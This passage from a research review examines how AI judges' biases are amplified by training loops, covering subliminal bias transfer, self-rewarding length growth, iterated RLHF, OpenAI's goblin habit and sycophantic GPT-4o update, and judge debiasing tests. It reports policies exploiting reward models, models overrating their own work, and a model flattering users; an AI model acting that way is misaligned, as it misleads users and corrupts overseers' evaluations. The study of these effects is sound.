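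Each run had a matching run with the same starting weights and prompts but a judge with a preference for a different animal. The difference between the two runs isolates the effect of the animal preference from everything else that training changed. This comparison was necessary because the preference accounted for only 0.4 to 4% of the judges' total effect.

The students moved towards their judge's animal in 17 of the 46 valid combinations of model, judge, task and animals. In a typical case, the odds of one animal's name relative to the other's differed by only about 7% between the two runs, and the students' answers hardly changed. In two cases, Kim and Choi also removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges disagreed, and the shift disappeared. A judge's very weak preference can therefore affect a student, at least when the two are copies of the same model. Kim and Choi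 detected no transfer with judges from the other model family.

A 7% difference in the odds is about what a 52–48 judge produces in one round of the idealised retraining loop. It would matter only if it kept accumulating, and 80 steps are too few to show whether it would. Preferences more closely related to the answers had a more visible effect. When the judges favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some students' answers became more so.

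In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) trained a student on pairs of winners and losers instead of scores. Student and judge were both Qwen 2.5 7B, and the student again wrote lists of numbers. For each prompt, the winner was the list whose probability under the judge rose most when the judge's instructions said it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and the loser was the list whose probability rose least. DPO on these pairs made the student more likely to name that animal as its favourite, while swapping the winners and losers made it less likely.

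This test is artificial because measuring the change in probability removes all of the judge's ordinary preferences from the labels and leaves almost nothing but the bias. Magistrali and colleagues found no clear transfer in a preliminary test where the judge gave its verdicts in words, as prompted judges normally do.

### Planted and natural biases

Most of these experiments were designed to make an effect visible, so the teams planted the bias or used a starting model in which the feature and quality were closely linked. In the main keyword experiment, when only one answer in a training pair had the keyword, that answer won more than 99% of the time. The trained models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current systems, and the training runs were short. Results from a planted bias overstate how much a slight bias would grow, though short runs have the opposite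 effect.

The models also already produced these features. Natural flaws in a judge may be much harder for a model to find. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used GRPO to train models against judges that had not been tampered with, on tasks where the judge compares an answer with a reference solution. Before training, only 19 of 174,760 answers (about one in 9,200) contained any of 14 types of pattern associated with fooling a judge. Training has little to reinforce when patterns are this rare, so many natural loopholes are less dangerous than a planted one. However, bold text, long answers and a confident tone are common from the start.

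Natural biases can still make a model worse in a single training run. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on rubric scores without planting any bias, and the overall quality of their answers fell. A stronger judge reduced the decline on medical prompts from 2.26 to 0.95 on the study's scale. Much of the remaining problem came from the rubrics, which rewarded completeness more directly than they penalised wordiness or factual errors, so the judge could apply every criterion correctly and still favour the worse answer.

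Whether the model can trigger the judge's errors seems to matter more than how many errors the judge makes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with automatic checkers, concludes that random errors mostly delay learning. Systematic errors that the model can't trigger lower accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. When a model can earn rewards for wrong answers by adding some feature to them, its progress stops or its performance collapses. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) similarly found in controlled experiments that the outcome depended on the type of systematic error, not just its overall rate. These checkers mark answers right or wrong, so the findings may not apply exactly to judging style.

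None of these studies trains copies of one base model against judges that differ only in their reward gap (say 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2) and measures how the feature's share depends on the gap. Such an experiment would need many answers and repeated training runs. In one round of the idealised loop, a 52–48 judge raises a feature from 10% of answers to 10.7%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 26,000 answers from each model, compared with the 500 in the keyword experiment. Training runs also vary by chance, which is why Kim and Choi repeated each comparison 8 to 28 times. If a slight bias accumulates as the theory predicts, it should be much easier to measure after many rounds of judging and training than after one.

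## Experiments that repeat judging and training over several rounds

If a judge's bias builds up in a retraining loop, the feature the judge favours should become more common with each round. An early example involves the length of language models' answers.

### Answer length in self-rewarding models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues used one model, Llama 2 70B, as both writer and judge. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them out of 5. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for direct preference optimisation, and the resulting model wrote and judged the answers in the next round.

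The average answer grew by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second, reaching more than twice its original length. The second round also used 75% more training pairs, so these figures don't show that growth was speeding up by itself. The grading instructions reserved the fifth point for answers "without extraneous information", but the lower points rewarded covering more of the question.

The answers had probably improved too. GPT-4 preferred each model to the one before, and the researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts gave similar results. Yuan and colleagues note that length may have contributed to these ratings. It is unclear how much of the growth in length came from bias and how much from longer answers being more useful, because no run used a judge without a length preference.

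The judge also changed in every round, because it was the model in training. Its agreement with human rankings rose slightly, from 78.7% of pairs to 80.4% and then 81.7%, so its judgement had not deteriorated in general. But people had written the answers in that test, so the test doesn't show whether the judge was giving its own long answers increasingly generous scores.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method with Llama 3 8B but changed how the pairs were chosen. The winner was the shortest of the answers with nearly the highest score, and the loser was the longest of those with nearly the lowest. In one version, the model also compared its own judgements and learned from the better ones during the first two rounds. The table shows the average length of answers, in characters.

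| Rounds of self-judging | Yuan and colleagues | With length control | With length control and training in judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,092 | 1,943 | 1,943 |
| 1 | 1,552 | 1,983 | 1,949 |
| 2 | 2,552 | 1,940 | 2,001 |
| 3 | – | 1,967 | 2,064 |
| 4 | – | 2,005 | 2,003 |

With length control, answers grew by only about 3% over four rounds. The first column comes from a different, older model, so it isn't a proper control for the other two, but the paper reports that length control was essential to stop the answers from growing. Quality still improved on a GPT-4-based benchmark that adjusts for length, where the win rate rose from 25% to 35% with length control alone and to 39% with the extra training in judging.

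That extra training also introduced a length bias. When the model compared two of its judgements, it tended to choose the longer one, so the researchers had to discard pairs in which the winning judgement was too long. Adding a second layer of judging didn't remove the bias, because the same model did the judging in both layers.

A loop can also fail to improve skills that its prompts rarely exercise. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, accuracy on a test of grade-school maths fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds, although a separate score for maths, coding and reasoning rose from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 10. They attribute the weak results in this area to a shortage of reasoning tasks among the prompts, which would mean the judge was not at fault. A later variant, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), has the model judge individual steps of a mathematical solution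 instead of whole answers.

### Self-refinement without training

A model's scores can drift away from real quality even if nobody retrains it. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied self-refinement, in which a model writes a draft, lists the draft's faults and revises it, up to ten times. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version.

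The main task was translation into English from less widely used languages such as Yoruba. Each translation started at 0 and lost 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, with a minimum of −25. The bias is the model's score minus the true score, so a positive number means the model overrates its own work. A graduate student rated 50 Yoruba translations by each model before the first revision and after the tenth.

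| Model | Overrating before revision | Overrating after ten revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 points | 14.6 points |
| Gemini | 9.6 points | 17.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 points | 21.9 points |

The true quality of the translations hardly changed, so the growth in bias came from the models' rising scores. GPT-3.5's bias had less room to grow because it was already close to the maximum of 25.

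One sentence in the test was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes. GPT-4's first draft described four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater gave it −11. After two revisions, the sentence still described them this way. The human rater gave it −11 again, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect score.

Some of this growth would occur even if the judge had no preference for its own work. The loop accepts a new version only if it scores higher, so it tends to keep versions that the judge has overrated by chance. If eleven versions were equally good and the judge's errors were random, the version with the highest score would be overrated by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. Researchers could measure how much self-preference contributes by running the same loop with an equally accurate judge from another model family.

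The same caution applies to a related test by Xu and colleagues, in which three open-weight models picked the best of several of their own translations. Llama 2 7B overrated its work by 8.8 points with one candidate, 19.8 with eight and 20.9 with 32, so its bias had nearly levelled off. The other two models' bias was still rising slowly.

Larger models did better at self-refinement. Llama 2's bias kept growing in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions but began to level off after the fifth revision in the 70-billion-parameter version. When an evaluator with access to the correct translation showed the models where their errors were, the translations improved and the bias was lower. For GPT-4 and Gemini, the bias shrank as the revisions went on. The evaluator never supplied the corrections, so the models could fix many of these errors themselves once they had been pointed out.

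### Image generators trained on selected outputs

The clearest experiments over many rounds use images, because a program can classify each picture and count the results. Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory of retraining with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs divided equally among ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each round, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures, a simulated judge selected 2,500, and the researchers trained the generator on those.

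In the first test, the judge rewarded pictures according to the probability a classifier assigned to their showing an airplane. By the end of ten rounds, the generator produced almost only airplanes. The judge's preference was very strong. The reward gap was as large as 5, so the judge would choose a clear picture of an airplane over a clear picture of anything else more than 99% of the time.

The second test is closer to an accidental bias. The judge rewarded pictures for the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever that answer was. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares, which the paper plots but doesn't list, became more and more unequal. The researchers set the reward to 15 times the confidence, which magnified small differences. If the classifier's confidence were 2 percentage points higher for one class than for another, their rewards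 would differ by 0.3, equivalent to a 57–43 preference for the first class.

A standard measure of how realistic the pictures were improved during retraining even as the mix of classes became less balanced, so checking the quality of individual pictures would not have revealed the problem. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data, the class shares stayed roughly equal.

Wei and colleagues ran a similar loop for 20 rounds with a judge whose preferences shifted towards whatever the generator produced. When the judge started with a preference for airplanes, their share rose from about 10% to more than 95%. When it started with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate instead. The generator was the same in both runs, so the judge's initial preference determined which category won.

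The change in the judge's preference contributed little, however. In each round, only 1% of the new preference came from the generator's output, so the original preference still made up at least 82% of it after 20 rounds. The experiment therefore mainly shows the effect of a strong, nearly fixed bias. It doesn't test whether a small early lead can bias an initially neutral judge.

Even with this strong preference, the share of airplanes may have grown more slowly than the idealised formula predicts. With a gap of 5 and large K, the formula predicts that a class should rise from 10% to 94% in one round. But the generator produced 10,000 pictures per round and the judge kept 5,000, so if the judge kept no picture twice, the share of airplanes could at most double in a round.

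Real data limited the growth here too. With 90% real photographs in each round, the shares stayed close to equal whichever class the judge favoured. In another test with a preference for airplanes, the four classes that the researchers tracked fell from 10% each to between 6% and 8% when half of the training data were real, but stayed close to 10% when 80% were real.

### Drift without a judge

A feature can also become more common because a model is learning from its own output, with no judge involved. Part of this drift is random. Suppose 10% of outputs have a feature and the next model learns from N outputs chosen at random. If it reproduces them perfectly, its share will typically differ from 10% by

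√(0.1 × 0.9 / N)

For the 2,500 pictures that Ferbach and colleagues kept, this is 0.6 percentage points per round. The next table compares random drift with the steady push from a judge that prefers the feature 52 to 48, using the idealised loop with large K.

| Rounds | Increase caused by the judge | Typical drift, 2,500 outputs per round | Typical drift, 100 outputs per round |
|---|---|---|---|
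| 1 | 0.7 points | 0.6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 2 points | 9 points |
| 50 | 76 points | 4 points | 19 points |

With 2,500 outputs per round, a slight bias is about as large as the drift after one round and five times as large after ten. With only 100 outputs per round, the two are still similar after ten rounds. In a small experiment, drift could therefore look like amplification or hide it.

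Drift can also have a consistent direction. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiment, quotation marks became more common over 13 rounds even though nobody selected the text. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) retrained a language model on its own logical expressions, whose correctness a program could check. The expressions remained correct but became less varied. Adding fresh data slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it. *Fairness feedback loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) studied the social effects of such loops, and Ferbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that they can amplify bias.

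A loss of variety among the outputs could weaken the effect of a judge's bias by removing the feature the judge favours, or strengthen it by removing the differences in quality that would otherwise decide the judge's choices.

Researchers can separate the effect of selection from the effect of repeated training by running a second loop that keeps the same number of outputs, chosen at random. Everything else should be the same, including the starting model, the prompts and the amount of training. Any additional change in the judged loop is due to selection. Researchers can also reverse the judge's preference, as Wei and colleagues did by switching from airplanes to cats, and see whether the outcome reverses.

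Ferbach and colleagues ran three tests with photographs, none of which used random selection. They repeated the test that rewarded confidence, and three independent runs gave similar results. Random drift would have favoured different classes in different runs, so it can't explain much of the imbalance. The generator might still have tended to produce more of certain classes in every run, and only a loop with random selection could rule that out.

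### Reward models refitted after each round

The experiments so far don't test for self-confirming beliefs like those in Coate and Loury's model, because none of their judges learned from accurate results. To test for them, researchers could train two copies of a model using slightly different judges, one favouring method A and the other method B, and refit both judges on accurate labels after every round. If each copy ended up better at the method its judge had favoured, and each judge was right about its own copy, the initial beliefs would have been self-confirming. The next two studies don't make this comparison, but both refit a reward model on the policy's latest answers.

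Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters and a reward model of 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers. In each round, it compared pairs of the policy's newest answers, and the team trained a new small reward model on the results. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

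In the first round, the policy learned to exploit the small reward model. Once training had moved it far enough from its starting point, its answers were so bad that the large model scored them below zero. The gap between the two models' scores then narrowed from round to round, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far gave the best results.

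In this experiment, refitting reduced the judge's errors. But it could only correct differences from the large model's judgments, and the large model never changed. If that model had preferred bullet points, each new reward model would probably have learned the preference more accurately than the last.

The team also compared restarting each round from the original model with continuing from the previous round's policy. Policies that restarted improved in every round. Policies that continued kept the damage from earlier rounds, and their average score from the large model never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward models had been refitted. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. A better judge can't select good answers that the policy no longer produces. In the toy model, the effect of bias lasts for a different reason,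 which is that the favoured method has actually become better.

Gauthier and colleagues found a case in which refitting the reward model did not stop the policy from exploiting it. In their simulation, each answer was a point in a ten-dimensional space, and its true quality depended on its distance from an ideal point. The reward model was a small neural network that learned for 4,000 rounds from the true quality of only the latest 50 answers, five of them new each round. The policy first moved towards the ideal point but then drifted away because the reward model overrated other answers.

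The labels were perfectly accurate, so the failure came from limits on what the reward model could represent and retain. A larger network could substantially improve the result. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, larger reward models also did better, and keeping all earlier labels helped. These results suggest that refitting is more likely to shrink a bias when the reward model has enough capacity and retains what it learned about earlier answers.

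The same team ran 500 rounds with a real language model, Llama 3.2 1B. The reward model picked the best of eight answers, the policy learned from that answer, and a frozen copy of Llama supplied the labels for refitting the reward model. One version of the loop also accounted for how each answer would change the reward model. On 817 test questions, another AI judge preferred this version's answers 440 times and the ordinary version's 256 times, with 121 ties. The preferred version used the frozen labeller to choose answers as well as to refit the reward model, so it had better information during selection. The comparison covers only the final models and doesn't show whether the ordinary reward model's errors grew, levelled off or shrank along the way.

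## Cases in deployed models

Developers rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to link a habit in a finished model to the reward that encouraged it. OpenAI has done so in two cases, one involving a reward that favoured metaphors about goblins and the other an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

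The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced most of them to Nerdy, a personality that users could choose in ChatGPT. It instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

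The uneven spread of goblins doesn't by itself point to training. OpenAI argued that an internet trend would have spread more evenly, but a playful prompt might bring out goblins even if no reward had ever favoured them. OpenAI then got better evidence by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, tending to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

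Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that creatures appear more often in tasks where all answers score high. This comparison is still weaker evidence than a paired edit, because an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet the creatures also appeared without it. OpenAI therefore tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, mentions might triple from 3 to 9 per hundred answers with the prompt and from 3 to 9 per ten thousand without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from answers with the prompt to answers without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught small models to mention goblins under various prompts and found that such spreading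 depends on the prompt used in training.

The model's own outputs then spread the habit further. Developers often reuse a model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. This reuse resembles the retraining loop studied in theory. When OpenAI searched the samples prepared for GPT-5.5, it found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that the models overused the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

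OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, but it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. Retiring Nerdy only stopped users from selecting a prompt. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data already contained mentions of them.

OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant to the user's request. It became public when OpenAI posted the Codex prompt on GitHub, where the instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's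 *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

### How large the goblin bias was

The 76.2% figure measures how consistently the reward favoured creatures, not how strongly. OpenAI doesn't give the average reward gap or the spread of the other scores, but it describes the rewards for creature metaphors as "particularly high", which suggests more than a slight preference.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because OpenAI gives no absolute rates. A rise of 175% makes a word 2.75 times as common. That could be a rise from 1 to 2.75 mentions per hundred thousand answers, which few users would notice, or from 1 to 2.75 per hundred. Nor can the reward gap be calculated from the rise alone, because in the idealised formula for a rare feature, a gap of 0.08 at an optimisation strength of 13 would produce roughly the same rise as a gap of 1 at a strength of 1.

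The account also does not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of reusing answers. To do that, OpenAI would have had to train one version with the reward but without the reused answers, and another with the reused answers but without the reward. It reports no such runs, and no run that removed only the Nerdy reward. Some other part of training could therefore have contributed to the rise in both conditions.

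Even so, there is good evidence that a reward helped spread an unwanted habit. The reward favoured the words, which became more common during training and appeared in the next model's data. The case is also the best documented example of a habit passing from one deployed model to its successor. But it can't show that a small bias had a large effect, because the sizes of the bias and its effect are both unknown.

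OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the Nerdy reward, so we also can't be certain that the biased scorer was an AI judge. It probably was, because a simple program could hardly measure playfulness. Rewarding a few mentions of goblins may even have been appropriate within the Nerdy personality. They became a clear fault when they appeared in answers to people who had not asked for a playful style.

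### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's other case began on Thursday, 24 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

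OpenAI gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably increased the shift toward sycophancy.

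A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward deducts 0.3 points from a flattering answer and users' ratings add 0.2. The total is −0.1, so training makes flattery rarer. If the main reward then loses half its weight, its deduction shrinks to 0.15 and the total becomes +0.05. Training now makes flattery more common, although only the main reward's weight has changed. A developer who tested each reward separately would not see this.

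OpenAI's checks before the release also failed to stop the update. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. Such user trials measure, among other things, the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had just become a reward. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up by flattering people would probably do well in that trial.

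The bias here came from people. Users can't rate every answer a model writes during reinforcement learning, so some model presumably predicted their ratings, but OpenAI doesn't describe that step. The case therefore shows that training can amplify a bias in human feedback, but it provides little evidence about biases that originate in an AI judge. It's also impossible to compare the size of the original bias with the size of its effect, because OpenAI doesn't report how much more often users approved of flattering answers, how much weight their ratings had, or how much more sycophantic the model became.

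### Overused words and phrases

Researchers outside the companies have looked for similar effects in the words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "underscore". In the most direct test, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.2 3B before and after post-training. Both versions received the first half of each of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and continued the text. The word "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words before post-training and 124.9 times after. Of the 814 words that became significantly more common, 813 were also more common in the post-trained model's text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

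Post-training includes more than learning from preferences, so Juzek and Ward also tested whether people prefer these words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in similar countries. After excluding careless participants, they had about 4,000 ratings, 52.4% of which favored the version with more of the overused words.

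The 52.4% preference is almost exactly the 52–48 split in the earlier calculations, but the evidence for it is weaker than the main statistical test suggests. That test treats every rating as independent, although the same people rated many pairs and each pair received more than a hundred ratings. A second analysis allows for this, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero instead of from 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split.

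Even if the preference is real, it may not explain the overuse. It corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1, and in the idealised formula, an optimisation strength of about 35 would be needed for that gap to make "underscore" 29 times as common. A single word probably accounts for only part of the gap, so the required strength is probably higher. The adjective "nuanced" had the largest increase, yet participants chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. If so, raters' tastes in 2025 may differ from those of the people who labelled Llama's data.

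*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to AI judges. It examined the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y", a pattern that readers of English also associate with chatbots. The pattern is useful when someone might believe X, but chatbots often use it to reject an idea that nobody has suggested. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as it appeared in a collection of human writing. These ratios are rough because the human texts answered different questions and contained only 38 examples. More than half of the models' uses that the team examined were correct but unnecessary.

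The team then edited the answers and scored the versions. Where the phrase was unnecessary, three of five reward models preferred "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X" in 68% to 77% of the pairs that did not tie. A fourth had a weaker preference, and the fifth preferred the reverse order. Two prompted judges compared the original with a version that kept only Y. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral and higher scores favour the original, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.63 and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.52 when the context gave no reason to mention X. Neither judge favoured the phrase more strongly when it was needed. Removing X also shortens the answer, so some of Claude's preference could be for longer answers.

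Peng and colleagues also counted the phrase at successive stages of training in five families of open models. It became more common after supervised fine-tuning in all five, and still more common after direct preference optimisation in the two families where they could check. In the public preference data for those two families, the winning answers were 14.7% and 26.5% more likely to contain the phrase than the losing ones.

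These results are consistent with judges having made the phrase more common, but there are two difficulties. Fine-tuning on sample answers raised the frequency before any preference training, so judges can't be the only cause, unless they also helped select the samples. And ten of the twelve open models still used the phrase less than the human writers did, at under 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, while the commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times. The training that the team could observe therefore did not make the phrase as common as it is in the commercial models. Peng and colleagues describe their evidence on training as observational.

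Studies of overall style differ on how much post-training matters. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had models continue the same human-written openings before and after post-training, and kept only continuations of similar length. Pangram, an AI-writing detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts but only 9.2% of their base versions' texts. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found no significant difference between base and post-trained versions in how far their style departed from its baseline, but it compared only four pairs of models, too few to rule out a difference. The results may also be compatible, because post-training could replace some unusual habits with others that are easier to detect.

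Neither study separates preference training from the rest of post-training. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on the English version of "not X, but Y", nevertheless calls human feedback "probably the decisive" source of the pattern, ahead of advertising copy and motivational posts on the web. It bases this claim on an earlier paper by Juzek and Ward, which studied single words and did not establish the cause.

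### Why a model's answers rarely reveal the cause

The goblins are a rare case where outsiders' guesses can be checked against the developer's explanation. Shortly before that explanation appeared, the forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collected several theories. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that a few human raters had liked goblins and that training had amplified that preference. Others blamed programmers' slang or the model's efforts to reason about its own training. Arena, a website where people compare models, had confirmed from its own traffic that GPT models' use of creature words had changed over time, but it was impossible to tell from those counts which theory was right.

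The post's author also asked five GPT models, ten times each, to name a creature beginning with G. Without special instructions, GPT-5.5 always answered "giraffe", while GPT-5.2 said "goblin" half the time. After similar results with other questions, the author thought preference training was probably not the cause. But the habit mainly appeared in metaphors, which a request for an animal's name doesn't call for. Ten answers are also far too few to rule out a rare habit, since a word that appears in one answer in a hundred would be missing from all ten about 90% of the time.

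Fashion is hard to rule out because it can affect every stage of training. Juzek and Ward note that almost all the words chatbots overuse were already becoming more popular before chatbots existed. A fashionable word appears more often in the text a model first learns from, in the sample answers people write for it, and perhaps in the answers raters prefer. The overuse of "goblin" may have begun this way too. The blogger Ace Linguist (2026) found the word in a ChatGPT conversation from March 2025, months before GPT-5.1, and had assumed the model was imitating Tumblr humour. One person's chat history is slight evidence, but selection can only amplify a word that a model already uses.

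Preference data have a similar problem, because a phrase can appear more often in winning answers for two reasons, and each requires a different test. The judge may favor the phrase, or better answers may happen to contain it, as with the keyword "AI" in experiments by Hahm and colleagues.

| Possible cause of an overused phrase | Test |
|---|---|
| Text from the first phase of training | Give the base model and the finished model the same prompts |
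| Sample answers used for fine-tuning | Repeat the fine-tuning without the samples that contain the phrase |
| A preference among raters or AI judges | Repeat the preference training with the phrase edited out of both answers in each pair |
| A change in what users ask for | Give successive versions of the model the same prompts |

Outsiders can run only the last of these tests on most commercial models, because the companies don't release the base model or the training data. They can run all four on open models. Peng and colleagues propose a version of the third test in which researchers keep the starting model, data sources, prompts and amount of training fixed, and repeat each run several times.

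All of these tests also require someone to have noticed the habit. The forum essay *The goblins are the paperclips* points out that OpenAI's problem was easy to notice because it showed up as a single noun, which a text search can find. If a reward had instead made ChatGPT slightly too confident, there would have been no single word to search for.

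## Tests of countermeasures

A developer who has found a bias can try to correct the judge, change how training uses its scores, change the training data, or choose tasks that a program can check. Most trials measure only whether the judge's verdicts improve, and don't train a model on the corrected verdicts.

### Changing what the judge is told and shown

The easiest measure is to warn the judge. Yin, Wu and colleagues tested this with three judges and seven biases in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026). In one condition, the prompt named and described the bias. In another, the judge gave a verdict, reviewed it for signs of the bias, then decided again. The table shows how often Gemma 4 26B, which had the most room to improve, picked the correct answer.

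| Possible source of bias | Plain prompt | With a warning | With self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 51% | 75% | 66% |
| Greater length | 76% | 75% | 92% |
| Professional formatting | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| Confident tone | 93% | 96% | 96% |

Self-review helped in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, but it needs extra calls to the model. It was also less effective than a warning when answers contained invented citations. With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 of these cases wrong. A warning corrected 62 of them and self-review only 28. When reviewing its verdicts, Claude typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still judged its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

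Self-review also worked better when the developer knew which bias to look for. On the length test, Claude's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 98.6% when it was asked to check for length bias, but only to 94.8% when it was asked about bias in general. A separate model trained to detect four of the biases did worse than no correction in five of nine tests on the other three biases.

In the tests of citations, formatting and tone, the misleading feature was always in the wrong answer. A judge that had started penalizing all formatting would therefore have scored well, and a model trained on its verdicts might stop using headings where they help.

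Soumik compared nine judge set-ups, including a plain prompt, on ordinary comparisons labelled by people and on adversarial ones in which the worse answer looks appealing. In the set-up that did best on ordinary comparisons, the judge scores five criteria and reasons step by step, repeats this with the answers in the opposite order, and declares a tie if the two verdicts differ. The table shows agreement with the correct labels.

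| Judge | Ordinary, plain prompt | Ordinary, combination | Adversarial, plain prompt | Adversarial, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 70% | 74% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 71% | 80% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 70% | 67% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 66% | 73% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 66% | 84% | 77% |

The combination doubles the number of calls, although a comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash still cost only about a tenth of a cent. The combination does badly on adversarial pairs mainly because of the tie rule, since one answer in each pair is clearly better and a tie is always wrong. Swapping the order alone lowered the accuracy of all five judges on these pairs. Step-by-step reasoning in a single order avoided this problem and raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%.

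Countermeasures that improved a judge's agreement with people did not always reduce its bias. With the combination, Claude agreed with people far more often, but its preference for markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73 on Soumik's scale. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered it to 0.49, still a strong preference. No set-up consistently reduced length bias across the judges. A developer who chose a set-up by its agreement score could therefore pick one that leaves the most easily exploited bias in place.

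Even when names are removed from answers, a judge may still respond to its own style, so *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) disguised the answers themselves. There may have been little favouritism to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control for difficult questions to this kind of test, two of three judges picked their own wrong answers less often than other models' wrong answers. The third, Llama 4 Scout, picked its own 6 to 8 percentage points more often. Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably remove favouritism either. On a maths test, three Qwen2.5 models that reasoned this way still favoured their own wrong answers by 8 to 19 points after the control.

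Disguising the style of answers can reduce a judge's bias toward related models. In the preference leakage experiment by Li and colleagues, rewriting the answers roughly halved the judges' preference for their own students. However, each rewrite requires another model call and may change the content the judge is supposed to assess.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

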